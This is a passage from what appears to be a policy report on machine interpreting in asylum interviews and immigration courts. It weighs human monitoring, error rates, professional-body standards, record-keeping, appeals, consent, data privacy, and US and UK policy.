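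If she hears a serious error, she has to step in by signaling to her partner rather than calling out a correction. One of them then asks the judge for permission to confer. If they agree that the interpretation was wrong, they correct the record on behalf of the team. They can settle many doubts without interrupting if they sit close together or, when working remotely, use a private channel.

NAJIT describes the support role as "cognitively less demanding" than speaking, which lets the interpreter recover before her next turn. If so, one monitor could perhaps stay accurate for longer than one interpreter working alone. But the support interpreter has a reason to stay alert, because she will speak again within 20 minutes. A monitor who only listens has no turn to prepare for and no partner to consult, and the software can't flag uncertainty about what the claimant said unless its developers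 have built in that feature.

The research behind NAJIT's time limits is fairly limited. The association relies mainly on professional guidelines and older work, including the 1998 Geneva study, which was a pilot. These sources concern human interpreters, so they can't show how long someone can usefully monitor machine interpreting.

Many courts don't provide teams even for human interpreting. According to NAJIT, American Sign Language interpreters have routinely worked in pairs for decades, but courts are much less consistent about pairing spoken-language interpreters. When a court can find only one interpreter, NAJIT's model letter to the judge recommends a ten-minute break for every 30 minutes of interpreting. The Administrative Office of the Illinois Courts' *Team Interpreting BenchCard*, a guide for judges, suggests breaks every 20 minutes but calls them far less preferable than a team.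 Until somebody has tested monitors, an agency should give them at least the same breaks.

#### Why attention fades

People are bad at watching for rare events. Psychologists began to study this in the 1940s because radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. Vlachopoulos applies the idea to interpreters, drawing on a 2026 law journal article by Htin, who writes that operators disengage when an AI system is right most of the time. Vlachopoulos concludes that the system may fail when the human is paying least attention.

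This is a plausible prediction about interpreters, not a measured result. Following a conversation in two languages keeps the mind busier than watching a radar screen, so an interpreter monitoring the machine might sustain her attention better. But her attention could also be worse, because she has to listen to a frightened person describe violence while having nothing to do herself.

Vlachopoulos also argues that interpreters need separate training for supervision. In a survey he describes, many of the 49 experienced interpreters from Greece, Cyprus and Italy expected the profession to move towards supervising and correcting AI. A good interpreter may not be a good supervisor, because interpreters learn to keep going and let small things pass, while a monitor has to decide within a second or two whether to stop a government official in mid-sentence.

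An agency could give the monitor a more active job. In consecutive interpreting, the software could show her each English sentence and speak it only after she approves it. That would add a few seconds to each answer, but she could fix mistakes before the officer heard them, which would make live monitoring more like checking a written translation. After the first hundred sentences, she might start approving them without really checking them, so the agency should test her on practice interviews with planted errors.

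Another option is to divide the interview between the software and the interpreter. The software could handle routine parts, such as addresses and the explanation of the procedure, while the interpreter listens. She could then take over for the account of persecution, so that she is fresh for the part on which credibility mostly depends. Errors in the routine parts, such as a wrong date of birth, can still matter.

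Monitoring also can't correct everything that makes machine speech hard to follow. Vlachopoulos reports an experiment by Matsushita with 56 journalists at a press conference in Japan. Those who heard a human interpreter scored 4.5 out of 10 on comprehension, and those who heard a machine scored 3.7, although the machine group did better on two questions. Listeners found the machine's flat delivery tiring. Newer synthetic voices are more expressive, so the comprehension gap may have narrowed.

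### How many errors get past a monitor?

A simple formula shows what a monitor can achieve. Let N be the number of utterances in an interview, e the share in which the software makes a critical error, and d the share of those errors that the monitor detects. The expected number of undetected critical errors is:

N × e × (1 − d)

Suppose an interview has 300 questions and 300 answers, so N = 600, and that e is 1% and d is 80%. On average, the software makes six critical errors and the monitor misses 600 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 1.2 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that she misses at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.002)^600, or about 70%.

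The next table varies both rates, again for 600 utterances. Each cell gives the expected number of undetected errors, with the chance of at least one in brackets. All the rates are invented.

| Critical-error rate (e) | No monitor | d = 50% | d = 80% | d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18 (over 99%) | 9 (over 99%) | 3.6 (97%) | 0.9 (59%) |
| 1% | 6 (over 99%) | 3 (95%) | 1.2 (70%) | 0.3 (26%) |
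| 0.1% | 0.6 (45%) | 0.3 (26%) | 0.12 (11%) | 0.03 (3%) |

Better software can matter more than a monitor. With an error rate of 0.1% and no monitor, the officer hears 0.6 critical errors per interview, half as many as with a 1% error rate and a monitor who catches 80% of them. If the monitor stays, cutting the software's error rate tenfold has the same benefit as raising her detection rate from 80% to 98%. An agency is therefore making a mistake if it uses poor software and relies on the monitor to catch the errors.

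The error rate e and the detection rate d are linked, because a monitor may relax as errors become rarer and catch a smaller share of them. But if e falls from 1% to 0.1% and d drops from 80% to 50% as a result, the expected number of undetected errors still falls from 1.2 to 0.3. Fading attention makes the monitor less useful, but it isn't a reason to prefer less accurate software.

Her detection rate may also fall during the interview. If each half contains three errors and she catches 90% of them in the first half and 60% in the second, she misses an average of 0.3 and then 1.2, or 1.5 in total. Four-fifths of the missed errors would then come in the second half, when the officer may be asking about apparent contradictions.

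The formula also treats every detected error as harmless, which is optimistic. If the monitor corrects only 90% of detected errors in time to keep them from affecting the next question, the number of harmful errors rises from 1.2 to about 1.7. She will raise false alarms too. If she objects to 2% of the correct utterances, she will interrupt about 12 times unnecessarily and about five times for real errors. The officer may lose patience, and the monitor may stop raising her doubts.

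Errors also tend to cluster, for example when the line is bad or the software keeps mistranslating the same word. The average is still 1.2 missed errors per interview, but more interviews have none and a few have many. A monitor may find repeated mistakes easier to spot.

The same formula applies to an interpreter working without AI, with d as the share of her own errors that she notices. If she makes a critical error in 0.4% of utterances and corrects half of these errors, she also leaves 1.2 errors uncorrected. The agency would then be paying the same person for the same result from a more complicated system. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the software and the monitor together do better than the interpreter would alone. There seems to be no published detection rate for interpreters who monitor software in legal interviews.

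### Which arrangements would the professional bodies accept?

The table applies each body's wording to the four arrangements. Where it says "unclear", the text supports more than one reading.

| Body | AI help on screen | Live monitoring | Interpreter on call | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAJIT | Yes, if the interpreter controls it | No | No | No |
| EULITA | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |
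| International Federation of Translators | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| AUSIT (Hlavac) | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| CEPEJ | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

NAJIT's condition would rule out the courtroom screen in NAJIT's own scenario, because the court imposed the screen on the interpreter. The American Translators Association and the National Center for State Courts also want a human to interpret in court, so they would reject the same three arrangements as NAJIT.

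EULITA's position is unclear. Its rule that a qualified professional must check the outcome could allow a live monitor, and perhaps someone who reviews the recording before the decision. But it also recommends that a qualified interpreter stay responsible for any interpreting in a legal setting, which may rule out both. EULITA recommends pilot studies for the relevant language combinations before anyone puts a new proposal into practice. This is good advice on either reading, because a pilot could measure both e and d.

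The International Federation of Translators opposes unsupervised machine output, so live monitoring should meet its objection. The federation's paper doesn't discuss checking the output later, which is a kind of revision but comes after the harm that the federation worries about.

Hlavac counts both live monitoring and later correction as human oversight. He doesn't say which kinds of work they suit, as he does in his scale for written translation. An Australian court can therefore learn from the statement what live monitoring is, but not whether it is good enough for a hearing. Hlavac wants the monitor's role explained to the people who depend on her. They can then decide whether she may switch to human interpreting when the software performs badly.

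Other bodies ask for oversight without specifying what form it should take. NRPSI (2026), Britain's register of public service interpreters, accepts that AI can help with terminology and preparation, and wants "human oversight in high-stakes settings". The World Health Organization goes further, restricting its own use of AI to internal meetings, "under strict human supervision", according to Vlachopoulos.

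### CEPEJ's guidelines on ambiguity and AI

CEPEJ addresses the problem in two of its June 2026 guidelines. Guideline 10 is about ambiguity and doesn't mention AI. Guideline 14 covers AI-assisted and automated systems.

Under Guideline 10, the speaker, not the interpreter, is responsible for clarifying an ambiguous statement. CEPEJ lists vague references, unfinished statements and unclear pronouns as typical sources of ambiguity.

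Machine interpreting can defeat this rule without anyone noticing. In Spanish, *golpearon a su hermano* can mean that they beat his brother, her brother or your brother. An interpreter who can't tell from the context says so, and the judge asks whose brother it was. If software picks "his brother", the judge hears a clear English sentence and has no reason to ask. A monitor therefore has to listen for translations that are more specific than the original, as well as for wrong ones. Developers could make the software flag phrases with more than one meaning, but a court would need to test whether it does so reliably.

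In Guideline 14, CEPEJ calls for "appropriate human oversight" of AI systems, but asks for ways to verify or correct the output only "where necessary". In Guideline 15, it adds that courts should periodically review their use of such systems.

Guideline 14 doesn't require the overseer to know both languages, be present at the hearing or have the power to stop it, and it sets no limit on how long the overseer may work without a break. A court could say it had followed the guideline whether it stationed a qualified interpreter beside the machine or asked a clerk to look at a few transcripts each year, even if the clerk read only one of the languages and so couldn't catch mistranslations.

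If a court has to use an untrained bilingual member of the community as an interpreter, CEPEJ says it should check that person's language skills and independence, keep the questions short and record the session where the law allows. CEPEJ gives no comparable list for courts that use software. This may be deliberate, since the technology changes quickly and the guidelines have to suit very different legal systems, but it leaves each court to devise its own safeguards.

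The guidelines also cover only judicial bodies, such as courts and prosecutors. A judge hearing an asylum appeal should follow them, but they don't address the government official who conducts the initial interview, where the claimant usually gives her full account for the first time.

The closest thing to a stopping rule is Guideline 13, under which a court should pause when technical conditions seriously impair the interpretation. A missing "not" is harder to notice than a dropped call because only someone who knows both languages can detect it. A court could address most of this problem with its own short rule requiring a qualified interpreter to listen to both languages throughout, with the power to interrupt at any time, and to hand over to a colleague at fixed intervals.

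## Responsibility, records, consent and complaints

Even a careful monitor or reviewer will miss some errors. The claimant then needs someone who is accountable for the mistake, a record to prove it, and a way to get the decision changed. The record matters most, because without the claimant's original words nobody can show that the English version was wrong. Consent protects claimants less than guidance on AI interpreting suggests, because a frightened or detained person is rarely free to refuse.

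### Who answers for a mistake

Interpreters in US immigration courts must swear or affirm that they will interpret accurately, unless they work for the federal government. This oath guarantees little, since the courts don't require interpreters to hold any professional certificate, as Everett (2023) points out in the law review article *The Language of Record*. But the judge can at least question a human interpreter, and the government can stop hiring them.

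Software cannot take an oath, so the supplier's contract matters instead. Suppose an agency pays a $50,000 licence fee for a system that contributes to ten wrongful refusals. If the contract limits liability to that fee, as EULITA says some do, the agency could recover at most an average of $5,000 per case. The claimants would probably get nothing from the supplier because they have no contract with it. EULITA does not name suppliers or quote contracts, and an agency may be able to negotiate better terms.

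EULITA wants a qualified professional to remain responsible for every result, and wants the people who rely on the result to know who that professional is and which part of the work AI did. This would make it easier to find out what went wrong, but it wouldn't necessarily help the claimant. In the Sixth Circuit's *Deh v. Blanche* (2026), Efra Deh, a Mauritanian who had been refused asylum, asked for his case to be reopened. An interpreter who worked at the last of his three hearings could no longer work in the courts because the government had disqualified them. The immigration judge, the Board of Immigration Appeals and the federal appeals court still ruled against Deh, so the refusal stood.

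A named reviewer may also take the blame for errors she had no real chance of catching. For example, an agency might give her the machine's English transcript of a three-hour interview, an hour to check it and a form to sign. She can't hear the claimant's words, and if she refuses to sign, she may not get more work. Her signature would mainly protect the agency. To have real control, she needs the original recording, enough time to compare it with the English, and the power to withhold approval or have the officer repeat a question.

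Each party should therefore be responsible for what it controls. A reviewer can answer for what she had the time and means to check, but the agency chose the software and set her workload. The SAFE-AI Task Force, an interpreting industry group that published guidance on AI in 2024, similarly holds suppliers and buyers jointly accountable, as Foley explains in *Embracing AI in Regulated Industries Without Compromising Meaningful Access*. Buyers have to validate the tool's accuracy, train staff, and limit what they use it for. An agency could apply this by naming in each file both the reviewer and the official who approved the software for that language.

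### What the record should contain

In Guideline 5, CEPEJ notes that interpreting leaves no record unless a court keeps one. A recording of both the original speech and the interpretation lets an appeal court check for errors and protects interpreters against false accusations. In CEPEJ's example, a parent takes part remotely in a family case in English, which is not their first language. The recording would let a later court check whether the interpreter conveyed hesitation and emotion as well as meaning.

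Under the vaguer Guideline 15, courts should document the type of interpreting and the general technical setting. A note such as "AI interpreting by video link" might satisfy this guideline but would not help anyone find an error.

For machine interpreting, the file should contain a recording of the claimant's speech, the software's transcript of it, the translation, and any audio or captions each person received. It should also give the software version and the time of every correction by a monitor. Developers update their models often, so running the recording through a later version may not reproduce a mistake.

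A machine transcript can't replace the audio. *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study of speech recognition software cited by Foley, found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcriptions, and 38% of these could cause harmful misunderstandings. Current software probably makes fewer of these errors, but if a court kept only the transcript, an invented sentence would look like the claimant's own words.

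The recording also has to capture what the claimant heard. If she listens through earphones, a courtroom microphone picks up the judge's English question but not the machine's Spanish version of it. If the machine mistranslated the question, nobody could later show that she had answered a different one.

### What US immigration courts record

Immigration courts must record all hearings verbatim. In a memo to court staff, *Cancellation of Operating Policies and Procedures Memoranda 84-9 and 98-2*, Owen (2025) tells them to test the digital audio system before each hearing and notes that a recording failure can force the court to rehear a case. Judges may allow discussions off the record, but under the Department of Justice manual they summarise the results on the record afterwards.

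The immigration court doesn't prepare transcripts. The Board of Immigration Appeals prepares them for some appeals, but not normally for appeals against a refusal to reopen a case, such as Deh's. Under the Department of Justice's *Appeals of Immigration Judge Decisions*, the parties can ask for a copy of the audio without making a freedom-of-information request.

| Stage | Record | Are the claimant's original words in it? |
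|---|---|---|
| Asylum interview, applicant from inside the country | Officer's notes; the regulation requires no recording | No |
| Asylum interview after border screening, if USCIS kept the case | Recording and verbatim transcript | Yes, on the recording |
| Immigration court hearing | Audio recording | Yes, if the microphones picked them up |
| Appeal to the Board | English transcript, in some cases | No, only on the hearing audio |

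If the interpreter gets a date wrong, the officer writes the wrong date in his notes, and the government's lawyer can later use them to challenge the applicant's testimony in court. The applicant has no recording to prove what she said. According to Everett, the government's lawyer received these notes automatically in 2023, while the applicant had to request them.

### Proving an interpreting error on appeal

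The Ninth Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states, generally requires a claimant who blames the interpreting to provide evidence of a mistranslation and prove that a better translation would have changed the outcome. Everett lists three kinds of evidence that the court has accepted: wrongly translated words, answers that don't fit the questions, and a witness's statements that she is having difficulty.

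Many claims fail on the second requirement. Courts tend to treat a mistranslation as irrelevant if the judge believed the claimant but refused asylum because her fear didn't fit the legal definition.

It also helps if the interpreter makes the problem obvious. Everett describes *Amadou v. INS*, a case from 2000 about another Fulani speaker from Mauritania. The interpreter spoke a dialect from Sierra Leone and said during the hearing, "The interpreter doesn't understand". The Sixth Circuit ordered a new hearing. Deh, whose case came before the same court 26 years later, also thought his interpreter might have spoken a different dialect. But neither he nor his lawyer had objected at the hearing, and he couldn't identify any mistranslations.

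To get his case reopened, Deh needed new evidence that would probably change the result. To show that the hearing had violated his constitutional rights, he first had to show that the judge knew the interpreter couldn't translate accurately and did nothing. Deh argued that it is extremely difficult to find specific errors without a transcript in both languages. The Sixth Circuit replied that he could have obtained the audio and gone through it with another interpreter, or at least explained what he had meant to say.

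This reply is partly fair. Deh had a lawyer, the audio existed, and the court found serious contradictions in his first two hearings, which he hadn't challenged. In the Seventh Circuit's *Kuqo v. Ashcroft* (2004), an Albanian man lost for much the same reason. His lawyer had noticed a man at the back of the courtroom gesturing as if the interpreter had made a mistake, but the judge declined to ask that man for help. On appeal, Kuqo's lawyer admitted that another translator could have checked the recording, and the court noted that none had.

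But the court, in emphasising objections at the hearing, overlooks how little a claimant can check. She can say that she doesn't understand a question, but if she knows no English, she can't tell whether her answer was interpreted correctly. Her lawyer may not notice an error either. Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants*, a manual for defence lawyers, says that lawyers normally don't speak the client's language and can't personally detect most interpreting errors.

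Other rulings have been more favorable to applicants. Aymo, who had no lawyer, wrote to the Board in a language he barely spoke and urged it to read the hearing transcript. The Ninth Circuit (2018) decided that this was enough to raise the serious translation problems at his hearing. In a separate ruling, the Ninth Circuit (2018) sent back another asylum case because incompetent translation had affected the outcome. The same mistake might therefore lead to a new hearing in California (Ninth Circuit) but not in Ohio (Sixth Circuit).

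AI could make interpreting errors harder to prove. Amadou won partly because his interpreter spoke clumsy English and admitted confusion, but software can turn misrecognised speech into a smooth sentence. Tooby's manual suggests that a lawyer may notice when an interpreter is only summarising. That clue would be weaker with software, which in Ding's test left out less than the human interpreters but distorted more.

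Complete records of the machine's output would make errors easier to find. A lawyer could run the recording through a second system, list the passages where the two translations differ, and pay an interpreter to check only those. This might save a lot of work for Spanish, but the second system may be useless for Fulani or Ixil. The lawyer should also object at the start of the hearing, cite any known error rate for the language, and ask the court to save the output. The government would then find it harder to argue that the judge didn't know about the problem.

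Everett proposes that Congress either require the government to prove that the interpreting was adequate or create a presumption that errors harmed the claimant unless the government shows otherwise. The case for this is stronger when the government uses software, because the government chose the system and holds the records. Rehearing every disputed case would be expensive. It would be cheaper for the claimant to identify a disputed passage and for the government to pay a qualified interpreter to retranslate it.

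### Less time to find the error

For decisions made from 17 December 2026, most people will have 10 days instead of 30 to appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, according to The Rio Times' *US Cuts Immigrant Appeal Window to 10 Days* (2026). Certain asylum appeals keep the 30-day limit. Lerner (2026) reports in *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17* that the Board has also ruled that it can't extend the deadline on grounds of fairness.

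The shorter deadline comes from a rule that the Department of Justice first issued in February. Under that version, the Board dismisses an appeal by default unless a majority of its members vote to consider it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ Issue Final Rule Changing BIA Administrative Appellate Review Regulations* (2026). A court order had blocked several provisions by June, according to Sury's *New BIA Procedural Rules* (2026). The department published a final rule in November with only minor changes, according to NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026).

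The American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) objected in April that the Board would dismiss appeals before anyone had produced a transcript. This is a serious problem for appeals based on interpreting errors, because a claimant may have only days to get the audio, find and pay an interpreter, and identify the mistake. Otherwise she has to hope the Board will vote to hear her appeal based on a general complaint, like the one that failed in Deh's case.

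### Consent and the right to a human interpreter

As Spulak summarises the SAFE-AI guidance, people should be able to decline AI and be confident that a human will be available "in a timely manner", switch from AI to a human at any time, and refuse data collection without penalty. Spulak's own guide tells courts to get informed consent before using machine translation in face-to-face conversations, and to provide professionally translated information about the tool's limits and what happens to the data. Because Spulak rules out machine translation in the courtroom, this advice covers conversations elsewhere, such as at a service counter.

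Consent works well for simple tasks. Foley describes a Minnesota kiosk, piloted in 2023, where Hmong speakers could renew a driving licence in their own language. A notice told them that qualified interpreters could help with anything more complex. Anyone who distrusted the kiosk could ask for an interpreter, and a mistake in a licence renewal is usually easy to fix.

Suppose the Ixil speaker is in a detention centre, and an officer offers to interview her today through a tablet or in three weeks with an interpreter. She will probably choose the tablet, because refusing it means three more weeks in detention. The phrase "in a timely manner" should rule out such a choice, but it doesn't specify a number of days.

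She can't judge the risk either, since nobody has published an error rate for asylum interviews in Ixil. If the tablet explains the choice to her, a mistranslation could invalidate her consent. CHCF's *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (2026) reports that the US health department doesn't allow AI to replace a human interpreter in legal or consent-related contexts. Immigration agencies could apply the same principle by playing her an explanation recorded by a qualified Ixil interpreter, which would also help people who can't read.

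A claimant's consent to AI interpreting could later count against her. In one Seventh Circuit case, Kuqo spoke the Tosk dialect of Albanian and his interpreter spoke Gheg. After a short trial conversation, Kuqo's lawyer told the judge that his client understood the interpreter "perfectly", and Kuqo confirmed that he wanted to continue. The court cited that confirmation when it rejected his complaint. A court could similarly reject a complaint from a claimant who tapped "I agree" on a tablet, so the consent form should say that she keeps the right to challenge any errors.

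The right to switch to a human is useful only if someone notices a problem. Foley quotes Cristina Llop, a legal expert who reviewed AI-assisted conversations at legal aid centres and found "parallel conversations". The software might miss a detail such as "I never received the notice", and the adviser would give advice that didn't fit the case. Clients left thinking they had got the help they needed.

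An agency therefore can't use consent to excuse software it hasn't tested for the claimant's language. It should guarantee that asking for a human interpreter won't prolong her detention or count against her claim. If she becomes distressed or her answers stop making sense, officers should call an interpreter without waiting for her to ask. Foley recommends that staff treat complexity, urgency and emotional distress as reasons to switch to a human interpreter.

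### What a complaint procedure needs

Spulak says that a court's complaint procedure should specify at least:

- how to file a complaint and submit evidence
- who will decide it
- what information that person will consider, including how the court will obtain the machine's transcript
- what the court can do to put things right
- how the person will learn the outcome

People should keep their right to sue or appeal whether or not they use the complaints procedure. In asylum cases, the agency should also accept spoken complaints in the claimant's language, and the person deciding the complaint should know both languages or get a report from someone who does. If the agency hasn't yet decided the asylum claim, it should resolve the complaint first. If an immigration judge has already ruled, the claimant should appeal at once, because a complaint won't extend the deadline.

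CEPEJ wants complaint procedures to identify systemic problems rather than blame individuals, and courts to combine findings from many cases. This is especially useful for software, because one model may repeat a mistake in hundreds of interviews. If a complaint shows that the model translates *sindicado* as "union member" when the speaker means "accused", the agency should search its records for the word and tell everyone affected. When the government disqualifies a human interpreter, it should likewise review that interpreter's earlier hearings. Fixing the system doesn't help someone whose claim has already failed, so an error that could have affected the case should lead to a new interview or hearing.

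A low number of complaints isn't evidence of accuracy. The clients in Llop's review had no reason to complain, because they didn't know that anything had gone wrong.

### What happens to an asylum account in a commercial tool

An asylum account may include the names of relatives still at home, details of a rape or the location of a hiding place. When an official or volunteer enters it into an online tool, the text normally goes to the supplier's computers. Depending on the contract and settings, the supplier may store it, train future models on it, or let employees read parts of it to investigate misuse. A court order or security breach could expose whatever the supplier keeps. Removing the claimant's name may not be enough, because the village, the dates or her voice on a recording could still identify her.

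The chance that any one account will leak is probably small, but the harm could be severe if her persecutors can reach her family. Spulak suggests that courts consider developing their own applications, partly to control how these use and share information. Foley describes a children's hospital in Seattle that built AI translation into its own data system to keep patient information from third parties.

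Confidentiality can conflict with the need for a record. Spulak recommends letting people opt out of data storage, but also wants courts to keep the tool's inputs and outputs for later review. A claimant who refuses all storage might lose the only proof of a mistranslation. The agency can avoid this by treating the supplier's copy and the case record separately. Its contract should forbid the supplier to train AI on the claimant's account and require it to delete its copy once the agency has the full record. The agency should keep that record under restricted access until the last chance to appeal or reopen the case has passed.

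## What immigration authorities and courts require and use

US federal policy now encourages machine translation, and the main policy document doesn't mention human review. British policy keeps software out of asylum interviews and court hearings for now but allows it for everyday conversation in detention centres. EU law guarantees an interpreter in criminal and asylum cases without stating whether software could count as one. Practice doesn't always match policy. A US agency used a translation tool for about a year before listing it in its public inventory, and a British court clerk has played Google Translate to a defendant.

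### US federal policy since 2025

On 1 March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. It revoked a 2000 order that required federal agencies to improve access to their services for people with limited English. The new order didn't require agencies to stop offering services in other languages, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all*.

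In the Department of Justice memo *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (14 July 2025), Attorney General Pam Bondi told agencies how to carry out the order. She asked them to consider running programmes only in English where the law allows it. She also encouraged "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to communicate with people who have limited English. She didn't explain what counts as responsible use, and the department did not comment when Nextgov asked how agencies should limit the risks.

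The government's existing advice was much more cautious. A guide on digital.gov, which the General Services Administration runs, advised agencies not to rely solely on machine translation and to have a competent human translator check every translation. Bondi left that guide in place, but she withdrew the Justice Department's guidance on language access from 2002, 2011 and 2022 and suspended its public website on the subject, LEP.gov. Agencies therefore have a federal guide that recommends a human check and a newer document from the attorney general that promotes AI but omits the check. Neither is binding, so an agency short of money can easily skip the check.

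The memo does contain one accuracy requirement. If an agency considers a service in another language "mission critical", it should have the information translated accurately and add a note that the English version is authoritative. The requirement indirectly supports human review, but the note shifts the risk of translation errors to the reader. If software mistranslates a 5 March deadline as 15 March, the English date still counts, and a claimant who relied on the translation may be ten days late.

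Bondi promised draft replacement guidance within 180 days, or by about 10 January 2026. In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) page still described LEP.gov as temporarily suspended and the new guidance as forthcoming.

A memo can't override a statute or a regulation, so foreign-language evidence in an asylum case still needs a certified translation. The memo may matter more in state courts. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans national-origin discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including many state courts. The Justice Department used to treat poor language access as a possible violation even if nobody meant to discriminate. Under the memo, it will pursue only intentional discrimination. A state court that replaced interpreters with bad software to save money would be less likely to face federal enforcement, although state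 law or the Constitution might still stop it.

### Rules in the US immigration courts

The immigration courts had already withdrawn their own guidance on language access. On 6 February 2025, the acting director of the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), which runs these courts, issued memo PM 25-20. It cancelled a 2023 memo that had told judges to make sure people got interpreting in their preferred language. The 2023 memo had also called for "reasonable access" to translation outside the courtroom, for example to complete an application or read case documents.

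According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the acting director's two main reasons were that judges have no authority to gather evidence outside court and that many people may not need language help or may choose to waive it. The first reason may be correct, but the second is weak for someone like the Ixil speaker, who can't make an informed choice to waive help unless somebody first explains it in a language she understands.

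The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR) decided to rely on the Justice Department's language access plan, revised in January 2025, rather than return to its own 2004 guidance. Within weeks, the president revoked the order that had required agencies to improve language access, and in July Attorney General Pam Bondi announced plans to phase out "unnecessary multilingual offerings". It is therefore unclear how much weight a judge should give the plan. The court still arranges and pays for interpreting at hearings.

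EOIR issued its rule on generative AI, PM 25-40, in August 2025. According to AILA's *EOIR Policy Memorandum (PM 25-40) on Use of Generative AI* (2025), EOIR does not ban generative AI in its proceedings or require anyone to disclose its use, but individual judges or courts may set their own rules by standing order. Practitioners who file invented or erroneous AI content have probably breached their professional duties.

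A lawyer may therefore use a chatbot for the first draft of a translation without telling the judge, unless that judge has ordered disclosure, but the translation still needs a signed certificate. The threat of professional discipline has no effect in more than half of pending cases, because the person has no lawyer. For example, a cousin who translates a letter with an app and signs the certificate doesn't answer to any professional body. Adding a line to the certificate stating whether software produced the draft would take almost no effort and would help the judge decide which documents to examine more closely.

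No comparable memo covers machine interpreting at hearings. As of January 2026, EOIR's list of policy memos included PM 25-40 but no memo whose title refers to interpreting by software. The rule that interpreters must swear to interpret accurately implies a human interpreter, and a claimant's lawyer could argue that it excludes software. That argument is reasonable but untested, and EOIR could change the rule.

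### Translation tools at Homeland Security

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has the best-documented machine interpreting tool in US immigration work, "Real-Time Language Translation Services", developed with Microsoft Azure. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the July 2026 update to the department's public list of AI systems, which gives June 2025 as the date the tool went into use. The January 2026 version listed the tool as not yet deployed.

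Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told FedScoop that ICE had used the tool in immigration interviews for a year before the inventory listed it. He also praised the new entry for naming the supplier, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. The delay matters more to claimants than the quality of the entry, because a lawyer preparing an appeal in late 2025 could have read the inventory and wrongly concluded that no software was used in her client's interview.

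Homeland Security first decided that the tool didn't affect people's rights, apparently in part because staff wouldn't use it "alone for materials vital to an individual's rights or benefits". Just Security objected that agents would probably use it to explain migrants' rights and pass on deadlines, and that migrants who missed a deadline could lose those rights. The department now classes the tool as "high-impact", a category for AI whose output can be a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

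The White House Office of Management and Budget sets minimum requirements for such tools:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- monitoring for harmful effects
- adequate training for staff
- fail-safes that minimise harm
- a consistent appeal process
- a way for users to give feedback

None of these requires someone who knows both languages to be present. Testing could help a great deal if ICE measured critical errors in each language and stopped using the tool for the languages it handled badly. Training helps less, because a short course can't teach an agent a second language. An appeal process is of little use unless ICE records the original speech.

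Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or safely stop using the tool. Homeland Security published its updated entries about three months later. The department may have had the safeguards in place all along, but nobody outside it could check.

Earlier federal rules came closer to the professional associations' position. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* lists translation for legally binding processes among the uses that the Biden administration's rules treated as affecting rights. The budget office's 2024 memo on government AI, M-24-10, also included live machine interpreting without a competent interpreter present when the conversation directly informed an agency's decision. The memo treated the absence of a competent interpreter as a risk in itself, though it didn't ban unsupervised use.

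ICE still pays for human language services. In ICE (2025), a fact sheet on language services, the agency's removal branch reported spending $4.5 million on professional interpreting, translation and transcription in the 2024 fiscal year, and using a professional telephone line 13% more than the year before. These figures predate the Azure tool. If spending fell sharply after June 2025 but the number of interviews did not, the tool was probably replacing interpreters. If spending held steady, agents may be using the tool mainly for conversations that used to have no interpreter.

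There is less information about the border. According to *Faulty translations jeopardize asylum applications*, a summary of reporting by The Guardian, Customs and Border Protection built its own app, CBP Translate, on Google's cloud translation service, and immigration services staff used Google Translate. FedScoop later reported that border agents also used Google Translate. These accounts are two or three years old and give no detail on safeguards. The risk depends mostly on the purpose of the conversation. Using an app to ask whether someone needs water carries little risk, but a mistranslated answer about whether they are afraid to go home could stop an asylum claim before it starts.

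### Wisconsin's attempt to replace court interpreters

State courts hear most American criminal and family cases, so state legislatures can change far more hearings than EOIR can. In 2025, Wisconsin lawmakers introduced Senate Bill 357 and its companion, Assembly Bill 377, which would have let courts use AI in place of human interpreters.

In July 2025, the American Translators Association and nine other organisations, including language companies and groups representing deaf people, asked lawmakers to withdraw the Senate bill. They made general arguments against unsupervised AI and pointed out that Wisconsin has tens of thousands of speakers of languages such as Hmong, Burmese and Karen, for which there is little reliable bilingual text online. They also blamed the shortage of interpreters on the state's court budget, which they said was too small for current needs.

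Two of the organisations' arguments are weaker. They cited José María Rodríguez Uriarte, a father in Dane County who was wrongly blamed for his son's accidental death because of improper interpreting. His case is a strong argument for qualified interpreters, but it has little to do with AI, and a supporter of the bill could cite it to show what happens when a qualified interpreter isn't there. The organisations also called AI systems extremely expensive to buy and run, without giving a figure. A secure system built for courts might well be expensive, but a lawmaker who had seen a free phone app would want a cost comparison.

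They pointed lawmakers to existing standards for interpreting and to the SAFE-AI guidance, and offered to help draft future legislation. The Senate bill failed in March 2026, leaving Wisconsin's existing interpreter law in place and adding no new limits on AI. Its failure doesn't settle whether a clerk may use an app at a service counter, as dozens of California courts have done.

### The Home Office and asylum interviews

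In Britain, the rules on asylum interviews come largely from the Home Office. Under its Immigration Rules, it must provide an interpreter at public expense where necessary and choose one who can ensure appropriate communication, but the rules don't require a particular qualification. According to a post by the Professional Interpreters Alliance (2025), Baroness Coussins moved an amendment in the House of Lords on 13 October 2025 that would have given migrants and asylum seekers a right to "professional, qualified translators and interpreters" in their communications.

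Five days earlier, the Home Office had begun asking companies what software could do. Its *Auto-translation and transcription Request for Information* (2025) covered asylum operations, Border Force, Immigration Enforcement, visas and passports, and listed interpreting, translation and transcription as separate needs. The request was market research and didn't invite bids, and responses were due by 31 October. Companies had to return a signed confidentiality agreement with their answers, so outsiders may never learn what accuracy they promised.

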